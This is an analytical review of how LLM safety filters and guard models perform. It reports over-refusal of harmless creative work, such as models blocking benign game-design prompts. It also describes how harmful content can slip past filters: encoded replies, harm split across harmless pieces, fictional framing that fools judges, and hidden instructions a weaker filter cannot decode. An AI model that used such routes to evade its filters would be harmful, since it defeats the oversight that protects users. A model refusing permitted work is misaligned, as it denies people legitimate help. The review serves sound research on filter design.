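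Even recognising that a story is violent is difficult for classifiers. In *Trigger Warnings*, Wolska, Schröder and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict which stories on a fan-fiction site their writers had tagged with a violence warning. F1 ranged from 0.585 to 0.798, depending on the model and the test. A perfect detector of this kind would help readers avoid violent stories, but it wouldn't show whether a story broke a rule against promoting violence.

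*GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its guard model sometimes confused mentioning a sensitive subject with endorsing harm. Its developers also thought it was reasonable to flag certain prompts about covert poisoning and lethal methods that the test had labelled safe. A crime writer and a poisoner could ask the same question, and the wording alone may not show who is asking.

### Harmless creative writing that systems refuse

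Several studies have found that systems block creative work that breaks no sensible rule. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested AI tools on interactive story and game design tasks. Claude Fable 5 repeatedly blocked four harmless prompts from the tasks on plot, rules and puzzles as "violative cyber content". That label suggests that a separate classifier blocked the prompts, not the chatbot itself. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital.

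The problem also affected grading when Claude Sonnet 5, which scored the other models' work, refused to rate one puzzle that Gemini 3.5 Flash had written. Retrying or stating that the content was fictitious overcame some refusals. These remedies are practical for an honest game designer, but anyone can say that content is fictitious, so a filter can't treat the statement as proof of harmless intent.

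Some refusals in the study by Koenitz and colleagues were unrelated to safety. When asked about a game character's childhood fear of bananas, one model replied that it knew of no such game and didn't want to invent details. The researchers solved this by telling models to act as narrative designers. Simply counting refusals would have mixed this misunderstanding with the safety blocks.

*Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic tool for finding patterns in real conversations. The tool grouped flagged conversations by topic to help find groups that raised little concern on closer inspection. Anthropic's safety classifiers had often flagged discussions of the combat statistics of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy role-playing game. The mistake is understandable because such discussions are full of words for weapons and injuries. The classifiers have changed since then.

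Comedians interviewed for *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) described similar problems with chatbots. One who wrote dark material said the model wouldn't produce any because it seemed to be treating the comedian as suicidal. Another argued that writers can moderate themselves, since they don't have to use anything they dislike. That argument is stronger for a private draft than for a service that publishes its output automatically.

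Language models can also interfere with writing in ways that a count of refusals would miss. *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026) examined how models affect creative writing, and its annotators largely agreed on when a model had forced the writing into a more neutral tone. The models moralised more about harmless concepts than sensitive ones, possibly because they gave shorter, more cautious answers on sensitive subjects.

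### Restating a text or extracting its intent

An operator could have a language model restate each message in plain prose, so that the filter judges the kind of text it handles best. In the closest test of this idea, Xiao and colleagues' first experiment, removing style words made most models comply less with harmful requests. But that experiment only deleted words, and it measured refusals rather than a filter's accuracy. Restating a metaphor requires interpretation. The model could take a metaphor literally and leave its harmful meaning hidden, or it could read too much into a poem about frost killing the roses and cause a false positive.

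Fiction adds another difficulty because the restatement has to preserve what the writer is asking for. "Write a scene in which the butler poisons the colonel" should become "The user wants a murder scene for a detective story", not "The user wants to know how to poison someone". Restating also has the same weaknesses as translating first, including the cost of running a second model and the chance that it refuses.

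In a related approach, the chatbot states the writer's goal instead of giving a full restatement. *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (2024) describes a version in which the chatbot first states the essential intention behind a request, then answers in line with its safety policy. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) describes training a model to do this on worked examples.

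Those examples all include the same instruction to identify the intent, whether the request is harmful or harmless. Using the instruction only with harmful requests gave a stronger defence but made the model much less useful, presumably because the instruction became a signal to refuse. The model that wrote the harmful examples knew the hidden request in advance, so the examples show what a correct analysis looks like, but not how reliably a model can find the intent by itself.

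Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reactivating Alignment*, try to extract the intent without asking a model to state it. Their system, SENTINEL, compares short passages of the request with short passages of the reply that the chatbot has begun to write. It gives more weight to passages that match, on the assumption that a useful reply reflects what the user really wants. If *d* is the average distance between the embeddings of the weighted passages, SENTINEL chooses the weights that minimise

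*d*(request, reply) − *α*[*d*(request, request) + *d*(reply, reply)].

The first term favours passages that match across request and reply. The second term prevents the system from putting all the weight on one passage, and *α* sets the importance of this second term. SENTINEL then removes words with low weights, measures how strongly the remaining text activates the chatbot's tendency to refuse, and stops the reply if the result exceeds a threshold.

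The researchers tested SENTINEL on four older chatbots with seven kinds of disguised harmful request, none of them specifically verse. The table shows results without and with SENTINEL. The first column of figures gives harmful compliance for whichever kind of request produced the most.

| Chatbot | Highest harmful compliance | Borderline harmless requests refused | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
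| Llama 2 7B | 44.0% → 5.7% | 15.8% → 34.0% | 0.9% → 3.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% → 4.7% | 7.4% → 29.7% | 0.8% → 3.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 90.3% → 4.7% | 1.7% → 24.7% | 0.5% → 1.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 84.7% → 7.3% | 5.3% → 20.8% | 0.5% → 2.1% |

SENTINEL wrongly refused between a fifth and a third of the borderline requests. Chen, Wang and colleagues describe this as low over-refusal, and most of the competing defences they tested refused more, in one case 88%. SENTINEL also refused three to four times as many ordinary requests as the unprotected chatbots did. Out of 1,000,000 ordinary requests, the unprotected chatbots would wrongly refuse 5,300 to 9,300, while chatbots with SENTINEL would wrongly refuse 15,900 to 30,900.

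## Testing whether a filter reads meaning or form

Developers usually test a filter on examples they held out from its training data. A shortcut that works on the training data, such as reacting to a group's name, usually works on the held-out examples too. To find out whether a filter responds to meaning, testers need examples on which such shortcuts fail.

### How HateCheck works

Software engineers often test each thing a program should do with a separate set of inputs whose correct outputs they know. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied this method, called functional testing, to English hate speech. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees worried that filters flag counter-speech, which quotes or mentions a hateful statement to oppose it.

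HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. Eighteen of its 29 tests contain hateful statements, and the other 11 contain contrast cases. A program generates most cases by filling templates, such as "I hate ___" and its contrast "I love ___", with the names of seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. The researchers left out jokes because people disagree too much about which ones are hateful.

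Five trained annotators labelled each case, and at least four of them agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of the cases. The researchers removed the other cases and any made from the same templates, which left 3,728. The table shows how often a BERT classifier and Google's Perspective API were correct on some of the tests in 2020.

| Test | Correct answer | BERT | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
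| Direct threats | hateful | 87.2% | 100.0% |
| Implicit hate | hateful | 71.4% | 85.0% |
| Swearing that attacks no one | harmless | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Dislike of objects ("I really can't stand cauliflower") | harmless | 87.7% | 95.4% |
| Praise for a group ("I love ___") | harmless | 21.7% | 54.0% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | harmless | 26.6% | 15.6% |
| Negated hate ("No ___ deserves to die") | harmless | 12.8% | 3.8% |

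Implicit hate demeans a group without slurs, swear words or open insults. "Count your spoons after a ___ has visited" is an invented example.

Both filters could distinguish harmless from hateful swearing, probably because ordinary text contains plenty of each. But they usually flagged a hateful phrase even when the writer was rejecting it. An overall score would not have shown this difference. The BERT classifier was right on 63.2% of all cases, less than the 68.8% that a filter would have scored by flagging everything. SiftNinja, another commercial filter, got 86.6% of the harmless cases right but caught only 9.0% of the hateful ones.

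A good result on one of these tests shows only that a filter doesn't have that weakness on the sentences tested. HateCheck's sentences are short and stand alone, so they can't test how well a filter follows a conversation. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues therefore recommend using HateCheck alongside tests on real posts.

### HateCheck in other languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022), funded by Jigsaw, extended the tests to ten more languages. Native speakers with experience of hate speech research wrote 36,582 cases based on the English ones. They adapted idioms and insults instead of translating them literally, and chose groups relevant to each language, such as lower-caste people for Hindi. They wrote the Hindi cases in Latin letters.

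Three native speakers checked each case and disagreed more often than the English annotators had. The language experts attributed most of the disagreement to annotators who hadn't followed the guidelines, so the researchers kept the disputed cases and published all the labels. The cases also differ between languages, so a lower score in Polish than in Dutch could be partly due to harder Polish sentences.

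Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues trained a multilingual classifier on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. Its macro F1 was 84.7 (out of 100) on Spanish tweets set aside for testing but only 69.5 on the Spanish functional tests. Its hate speech training data included no Arabic, and it got about 10% of the Arabic counter-speech cases right.

None of the ten languages is low-resource by the usual standards. Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) built similar tests for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese in *SEAHateCheck*, keeping 13,579 cases on which three native speakers agreed. The models had the most trouble with tests containing slang, and also struggled with implicit hate and counter-speech. The paper's summary lists Tagalog as having the lowest accuracy, but its introduction singles out Vietnamese.

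### Five filters in eleven languages

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues used the English and multilingual suites to compare five filters that anyone can download:

- HurtLex, a word list that its makers translated from Italian into more than fifty languages
- a toxicity classifier trained on 14 languages, including eight of the eleven tested
- Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters
- Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters
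- PolyGuard-Qwen, a guard model with 7 billion parameters, trained on all eleven languages tested

The harmful texts were the implicit hate cases, about 140 per language. The harmless texts were 882 to 973 contrast cases per language, including counter-speech, negated hate, swearing that attacks no one and ordinary mentions of groups. The guard models were slow, so in most languages they were tested on a random sample of about 420 harmless cases.

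AUC measures how well a filter ranks the implicit hate above the contrast cases. Human annotators give only yes-or-no answers, so the researchers calculated their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hateful cases and the share of harmless cases they judged correctly. An annotator who gets 95% of the hateful cases and 90% of the harmless ones right has a balanced accuracy of 0.925. An AUC calculated from the same answers, with ties counting as half, is also 0.925, so the two measures are comparable. The word list gives no scores either, so its column also shows balanced accuracy.

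| Language | Annotators | PolyGuard | Qwen3Guard 8B | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Classifier | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Mandarin | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Italian | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Dutch | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| German | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
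| Portuguese | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Polish | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Romanised Hindi | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

In 51 of the 55 filter-language pairs, the filter scored reliably below the annotators, by 6 to 55 points. "Reliably" means that the 95% interval for the difference, estimated by repeatedly resampling the templates, lay entirely above zero. Even the best English result, PolyGuard's AUC of 0.87, was 12 points below the annotators' 0.99.

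Three of the four exceptions are the guard models in French. Annotators labelled 55% of the harmless French cases hateful, so the standard for French was low. The fourth is PolyGuard in Dutch, where the interval only just reached zero. The English standard may be unusually high, since the English suite kept only cases on which most annotators agreed. But 46 of the 50 pairs in the other languages also fell short.

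In nine languages, the two larger guard models each averaged an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard. In Arabic and romanised Hindi, they barely improved on it and stayed near chance, even though PolyGuard's training covered both languages. The older, simpler classifier ranked romanised Hindi better than any guard model, so a program could distinguish those cases.

### How romanised Hindi can look well treated

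Each cell in the next table gives the percentage of harmless cases the filter flagged, then the percentage of implicit hate it missed. The last column gives the range across the other eight languages.

| Filter | English | Arabic | Romanised Hindi | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7 / 60.7 | 4.3 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 13.6–41.5 / 54.3–85.0 |
| Classifier | 51.8 / 42.1 | 43.9 / 51.7 | 57.7 / 18.6 | 39.1–61.8 / 18.6–54.3 |
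| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41.3 / 15.0 | 43.4 / 49.7 | 22.7 / 72.1 | 40.0–49.9 / 19.3–42.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2 / 8.6 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 19.9 / 77.1 | 23.0–31.1 / 9.3–24.3 |
| PolyGuard | 60.7 / 0.7 | 69.0 / 15.9 | 56.7 / 40.0 | 58.9–65.4 / 1.4–5.7 |

False positives alone would be misleading for romanised Hindi in the tests by Sabadin and colleagues. Four of the five filters flagged less harmless text in romanised Hindi than in any other language. The word list flagged none because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, so it also missed all the hate. The larger Qwen3Guard flagged less harmless text in romanised Hindi than in English but missed about nine times as much implicit hate.

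A low false-positive rate can mean that a filter handles a language well or that it flags little in that language, harmful or not. A low miss rate can also mislead, because a filter may achieve it by flagging too much. PolyGuard missed almost none of the implicit hate in English, but it also flagged most of the harmless cases. In Arabic, it flagged more harmless text than in any other language and missed more hate than in any other except romanised Hindi.

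For both the word list and the classifier, languages with fewer errors of one kind tended to have more of the other. The word list flagged more harmless text and missed less hate in languages where it had more matching entries (rank correlation −0.91). The classifier used the same threshold in every language, but its typical score for a harmless case ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese, so it missed far more hate in French and flagged far more text in Portuguese. Setting a threshold for each language could even this out, but the AUC is so close to 0.5 that the classifier would still make many errors in both.

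### How large a gap chance produces

Sabadin and colleagues recommend reporting the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest error rates. But there will nearly always be a gap, even if a filter treats every language equally.

Suppose a filter has a true error rate of 10% in ten languages, and testers give it 100 cases in each. It won't make exactly ten errors every time. By chance it might make six in one language and fifteen in another. The standard deviation of a measured error rate is

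√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.1 × 0.9/100) = 0.03,

or 3 percentage points. On average, the highest and lowest of ten such measurements lie about 3.08 standard deviations apart, and 3.08 × 3 is about 9.2 points. A report could therefore say that the filter makes over twice as many errors in its worst language as in its best when there is no real difference between them.

The expected gap grows with the number of languages and shrinks slowly as testers add cases. These are the gaps, in percentage points, that Sabadin and colleagues found by simulation for a true error rate of 10% everywhere:

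| Languages compared | 50 cases each | 100 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

With ten languages, testers need about 200 cases per language for an 80% chance of detecting one language whose error rate is 10 points higher than the others'. For the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference, they need about 800, because halving the difference they can detect takes four times as many cases.

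Statisticians had already described the general problem. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that several common measures of differences between groups overestimate those differences on average. It warns that developers who trust these measures may give up more accuracy than necessary to close a gap that is smaller than it looks.

An ordinary confidence interval doesn't solve the problem. The usual method, the bootstrap, resamples the data many times and recalculates the gap each time. Because the highest rate minus the lowest can't be negative, the interval never included a true gap of zero in the simulations. When the true gap was 10 points, intervals that should have included it 95% of the time did so only 64–76% of the time.

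Sabadin and colleagues instead used a permutation test. They shuffled the results among the languages 5,000 times, which removed any real difference between languages, and measured the gap that remained each time. They then compared the average gap with the gap in the real data. Sentences made from one template tend to succeed or fail together, so the researchers moved all the results from a template as a block. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

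| Filter | Harmless flagged, real gap | Expected by chance | Implicit hate missed, real gap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7 | 8.5 | 45.7 | 19.7 |
| Classifier | 22.6 | 10.1 | 35.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9.9 (without Hindi) | 11.6 | 57.1 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 11.2 | 11.6 | 68.6 | 23.5 |
| PolyGuard | 12.3 | 12.6 | 39.3 | 12.7 |

For the two larger guard models, the differences in false positives are no larger than chance would produce, so the low false-positive rates for romanised Hindi may be luck. The differences in missed hate are much too large to be chance. They are still larger than chance would produce when Hindi is left out, and both models then miss hate most often in Arabic.

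### Limits of the five-filter test

Developers built the guard models to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, but here the models had to recognise hate speech in short statements. A safety policy might reasonably treat a message that quotes hate as unsafe, even though HateCheck labels it harmless. PolyGuard also usually judges a request together with the chatbot's reply, and here it had no reply. The results are therefore better evidence of how well these models work as ready-made hate speech filters than of how well they protect a chatbot.

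The sentences are also artificial, and each language has only about 20 templates for implicit hate, so the roughly 140 cases are less informative than the same number of independently written sentences would be. The harmful and harmless cases are not matched pairs, so they differ in topic and wording as well as in function. HateCheck has been public for years, so some of the filters may have been trained on its sentences, which would make their scores too high.

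All three researchers have a commercial interest in the result. Sabadin founded and runs Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations. Harding is a co-founder and Kingston is an adviser. They argue that filters should recognise what a message does instead of which words it contains, which is also the company's approach. They tested no Tuteliq product and published their code and the filters' individual results, so others can check the figures. Five existing filters did worse than people in the test, but it included no filter of the kind they recommend, so it gives no evidence that such a filter would do better.

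### General-purpose models on HateCheck

Some general-purpose models now get almost all of HateCheck right. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models, including DeepSeek Flash and Tencent's Hy4 Preview, on the full English suite in September 2026 and found balanced accuracies between 0.953 and 0.966. Older open models had done far worse on parts of the suite. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama 3, Mistral and Flan-T5 misjudged 77–94% of the counter-speech cases that quote hate.

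These scores are not directly comparable with PolyGuard's 0.87. The full suite includes threats and open insults, which are easier to recognise than implicit hate. Wang and Song also asked the models specifically about hate speech, so part of the guard models' weakness may come from being built to answer a different question. The general-purpose models may also have seen the test sentences in training.

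Wang and Song then checked whether the high averages hid differences between groups. They used 421 templates worded identically for all seven groups. If a model misses a hateful statement about women but catches the same statement about the other six groups, its excess error for women on that template is 1 − 0 = 1. If it misses the statement for all seven groups, the excess is 0. Averaged over the hateful templates, the excess for women was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash.

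The models' explanations suggest a reason. Hy4 Preview got 30 templates wrong for some groups, including women, but right for others. In 22 of these, it treated the statement about women as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status when the same words referred to another group. A model's explanation doesn't necessarily reflect how it reached its verdict. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't close the gap.

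The models also flagged harmless sentences about some groups more often than others, largely because the suite includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups. Most of the difference disappeared when Wang and Song compared otherwise identical sentences. The overall error rates therefore mostly reflect differences in the test sentences rather than in how the models treat the groups.

### Language models as judges

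Researchers who test chatbots often have a language model grade the replies, as Zhang and colleagues did, because people can't read all of them. The grading model does the same job as an output filter, and if the style of a reply affects its grade, the style will also affect the study's results.

In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues took 100 chatbot replies, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a list, a news report and a story. Human labellers agreed with the original labels on at least 99% of the new versions. The table shows the results for four safety judges.

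| Judge | Harmful missed: original | List | News | Story | Harmless flagged: original | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Three judges missed more harm in stories but also flagged fewer harmless replies, as they would with a higher threshold for flagging harm. Llama Guard 3 shifted slightly in the other direction. There were only 50 harmful replies, so WildGuard's increase in missed harm from 2% to 12% represents five replies, and the HarmBench classifier's increase represents twelve. If other judges react similarly, studies that ask chatbots for stories may underestimate how often the replies are harmful.

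Judges may learn such biases from their training data. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) notes that chatbots often apologise when they refuse, so an apology tends to accompany a safe reply. It concludes that safety judges are not robust to such surface features.

Rewriting a reply might subtly change its meaning, so Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, left 600 replies unchanged and added short framing texts around them. They also had most of the eight judge models grade the same replies repeatedly, to measure how often verdicts changed when the text did not. The framing barely affected most of the judges. Text that changed only the tone reversed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. DeepSeek's verdicts were inconsistent on 4.8% of the original replies, and no framing had a larger effect than that.

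Some framing texts also added a claim, and one of these reversed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts. A shorter grading prompt that told the same model to consider only harmful content reduced this to 1.7%. The original prompt had also told the model to ignore tone, so that instruction alone wasn't enough. None of the texts affected the guard model gpt-oss-safeguard. Grading each reply several times and taking the majority verdict helped little, because most of the errors were consistent.

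A judge that agrees with people on one set of replies may do badly on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,642 human labels and often found accuracy near chance when the model, topic and style of output changed. However, the sample contained only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful.

A model that judges safety against a written policy can react too much or too little to changes in that policy. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek gave a verdict of safe three times under the original wording, then switched to unsafe when words in the policy were replaced with synonyms. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges a safety definition that conflicted with what the judges had already learned, but the judges rarely changed their verdicts. An operator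 who rewrites a guard model's policy therefore needs to test whether the model follows the new version.

Judges can also disagree because they apply different standards of safety. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found strong disagreement even on English replies. In one category, Claude Haiku marked most replies as unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields, while other judges were more lenient. Using several judges would reveal such a disagreement, but people would still have to decide which standard to apply.

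*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study outside safety, had language models decide what compensation to offer people who complained. Complaints written in the style of older or college-educated people received only slightly better offers on average, but rewording a complaint often changed the amount offered. Rewriting the complaints in a standard style reduced some of the differences between groups, reversed others and didn't make individual decisions more stable. The study recommends measuring average differences between groups separately from the instability of individual decisions. If a change of style made a judge wrongly switch ten verdicts to "safe" and ten others to "unsafe", it would report the same overall rate of harm even though it had graded twenty replies differently.

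## What has been proved about the limits of filtering

A test can show that a filter fails on certain texts, but not whether a better filter would also fail. Two groups of researchers have tried to prove that some failures will remain however good filters become. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) used the theory of what computers can calculate at all. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) used cryptography, which often depends on what computers can't calculate in a reasonable time.

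### Why no procedure can judge every program

Chatbots can write computer programs, and an operator may want to block harmful programs. Whether a program is harmful depends on what it does when it runs. Glukhov and colleagues point out that Rice's theorem, from 1953, limits how well any filter can predict this. By the theorem, no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

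The usual proof starts by assuming that a checker can always tell whether a program will ever stop. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text, then runs forever if the checker answers "stops" and stops if it answers "runs forever". The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no checker can always be right.

A filter for programs faces the same obstacle. Suppose members of the detective-novel forum share small programs, and the moderator wants to block any program that displays the ending. For any program *Q*, a member can write a new program that runs *Q* without showing its output, then displays "The butler did it". The new program displays the ending if and only if *Q* stops. A filter that always judged such programs correctly could therefore be used to determine whether *Q* stops, and no procedure can determine that for every program.

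Even a short program can be hard to judge. For example, a program could search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and display the ending if it finds one. A conjecture from 1742 holds that no such number exists. To judge this program correctly, a filter would have to be right about whether the conjecture is true.

The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory. If memory is limited, one can determine the behaviour of a program that takes no outside input by running it until it stops or returns to an earlier state, after which it will repeat itself forever. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so this could take far too long to be useful. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't technically apply to real machines, but argue that predicting a program's behaviour is hard in practice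 too, citing the long struggle to detect malware.

A more serious limit is that the theorem covers only programs, while most text that filters check is ordinary prose. It does not show that a filter must misjudge an insult or a poem. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the argument, describes the theorem as a result about judging text by its meaning, but also says that the proof covers only "programs".

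In the November 2026 preprint *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long assume a language model that could produce any text. They show that a perfect filter, one that blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one, can exist if and only if some procedure can decide which texts are forbidden. Any such procedure can serve as the filter, and a perfect filter would itself be such a procedure.

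When no procedure can correctly classify every text as forbidden or permitted, every filter misclassifies infinitely many texts. If it misclassified only finitely many, developers could make it perfect by adding a list of corrections. A filter that never misses a forbidden text must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones.

A filter that is wrong about infinitely many texts may still rarely be wrong in practice. For example, it could misclassify every text longer than a million pages and classify all the others correctly, and no user would notice. Amer and colleagues stress that their results set no minimum for a filter's average error. If texts have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, so in principle a filter could classify them all correctly using a complete list, though the list would be far too long to compile.

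### Meaning that survives re-encoding

Glukhov and colleagues' other main argument applies even when texts have a maximum length. They assume that an encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the recipient can decode it, and that the model can encode its reply in any way the user asks. They also assume that the filter receives only the reply, with no information about which codes the user has.

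Suppose the forum's chatbot can give only four replies: "The butler did it", "It rained on Tuesday", "The train was late" and "The soup was cold". Only the first, a spoiler, is forbidden. A user might have a private table that swaps the spoiler with "It rained on Tuesday", so that reply gives away the ending to that user. Other users might have tables that swap the spoiler with one of the other two replies. The filter can't detect which table a user has, if any, so any of the harmless replies might convey the spoiler.

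Glukhov and colleagues conclude that such a filter must either block every text of up to *n* tokens or allow them all.

This conclusion depends on treating a possible hidden meaning as a real one. A practical filter instead estimates how likely a text is to be harmful, and nearly every remark about rain is about the weather. The theorem rules out certainty, but a filter's estimates can still be good. Glukhov and colleagues also define harm by what the recipient can decode, which better suits a ban on revealing a secret. Amer and colleagues treat the forbidden texts as a fixed set, which better suits a ban on listed slurs and is why they can say that perfect filtering of short texts is possible in principle.

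The user also has to tell the model in the request which code to use. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover a filter that reads the request and the reply together. Not every model can carry out every encoding, although they expected models to improve at this.

A message in a language that a filter can't interpret works much like one in a secret code, because the recipient can still understand it. The Qwen3Guard models, which missed most of the implicit hate in romanised Hindi, were roughly in this position. But developers can train a filter on a language, unlike a secret code, so the theorem doesn't make those misses permanent. An operator who instead blocked everything the filter couldn't interpret would block everyone who writes in that language.

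Glukhov and colleagues also argue that a user can combine several harmless replies into a harmful whole. For example, one reply might reveal who was in the pantry and another who owned the poison, and together they would identify the murderer. A filter that judges each reply separately would miss this. Roblox's filter similarly did badly when harm built up over several messages. But the user must know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together, so a chatbot that supplies all the pieces may still have told the user nothing new.

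Glukhov and colleagues conclude from these arguments that developers should treat filtering as a computer security problem instead of relying on better classifiers. Security engineers often limit what an untrusted input can do, for instance by controlling which files and tools it can reach. One of the paper's proposals is to allow only inputs and outputs that the operator has approved in advance. This gives firm control over each text but removes much of the reason for using a chatbot.

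### When the filter has less computing power than the model

Ball and colleagues study procedures that exist but take too long to run. Their main theorem concerns a powerful model that gives harmful replies to some prompts and a much faster filter meant to block those prompts. The filter's developers may train it on examples and on the model's replies, but the filter has no access to the model's internals. It must pass nearly all ordinary prompts, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.

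The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a long series of steps to solve. Each step needs the result of the one before, so more processors don't help. Cryptographers proposed such puzzles in 1996 and have good reasons to believe they are as slow to solve as intended, but no proof.

Under this assumption, Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of ordinary prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from the ordinary ones. The model still responds harmfully to these prompts because it has time to uncover a meaning that the filter doesn't have time to find.

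*Lecture 18*, Marinov and Fitzgerald's (2026) notes on a lecture Gluch gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, states how much faster than the model a filter must be for the theorem to apply. If the model takes about *t* steps to produce a token, the filter must take far fewer than *t*^ε steps, where ε is some constant between 0 and 1. For example, if *t* were a trillion and ε were 0.5, the filter would have to take far fewer than a million steps.

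A filter that can't distinguish certain harmful prompts from ordinary ones flags both at about the same rate. If it flags 1% of the ordinary prompts, it will catch only about 1% of the harmful ones, and its AUC for separating the two will be barely above 0.5.

A second theorem shows that a model can exist whose harmful replies no efficient output filter can distinguish from another model's safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It applies only when harm is hard to recognise from the text. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients. The harm might become clear only after someone carried out the plan. The researchers agree that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise, as in an openly worded threat.

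The paper also covers filters that rewrite a prompt instead of blocking it, for example by normalising its spelling. It proves a similar limit for any kind of edit that a suitable hidden watermark in the text can survive. A filter that restated the whole prompt in new words might destroy such a watermark, so the theorem doesn't clearly cover it.

### From a possible model to the models in use

The main theorem shows that some model can defeat every filter that is much faster than the model itself. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that the theorem doesn't show that any particular model in use can be manipulated this way. The proof uses a model designed to find and follow hidden instructions, and Ball and colleagues accept that its behaviour may be contrived.

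Ball and colleagues give several reasons to take the result seriously anyway. A regulator who can't inspect a company's model needs a filter that works for any model, so one counterexample is enough to rule out a guarantee. This reason is much weaker for a company that trained the model itself and doesn't want to sabotage its own filter. They also point out that weaknesses that once seemed artificial have led to real losses, such as the theft of over $60 million from users of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum in 2016.

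The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds small experiments with two guard models, which generally passed more harmful requests when the requests had to be decoded first. The experiments show that a chatbot can sometimes interpret what its filter can't. They don't test the theorem, because developers could train a small guard model to recognise simple encodings, but no training would help it against the prompts in the proof.

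It is also unclear whether today's filters are weak enough for the theorem to apply. Ball and colleagues observe that Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters and that leading chatbots are much larger. But suppose a model takes a trillion steps and its filter takes 1% as many, or 10 billion. If *t* is the number of steps the model takes, the filter takes about *t*^0.83, so the theorem covers this filter only if ε is larger than 0.83. The theorem establishes that a suitable ε exists but does not give its value.

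Ball and colleagues prove that a filter much weaker than the model can fail. They conclude that developers must devote at least as many resources to safety as to capability, which is a broader claim than the proof supports. The proof doesn't show that a filter half as powerful as the model would fail, or that an equally powerful one would succeed.

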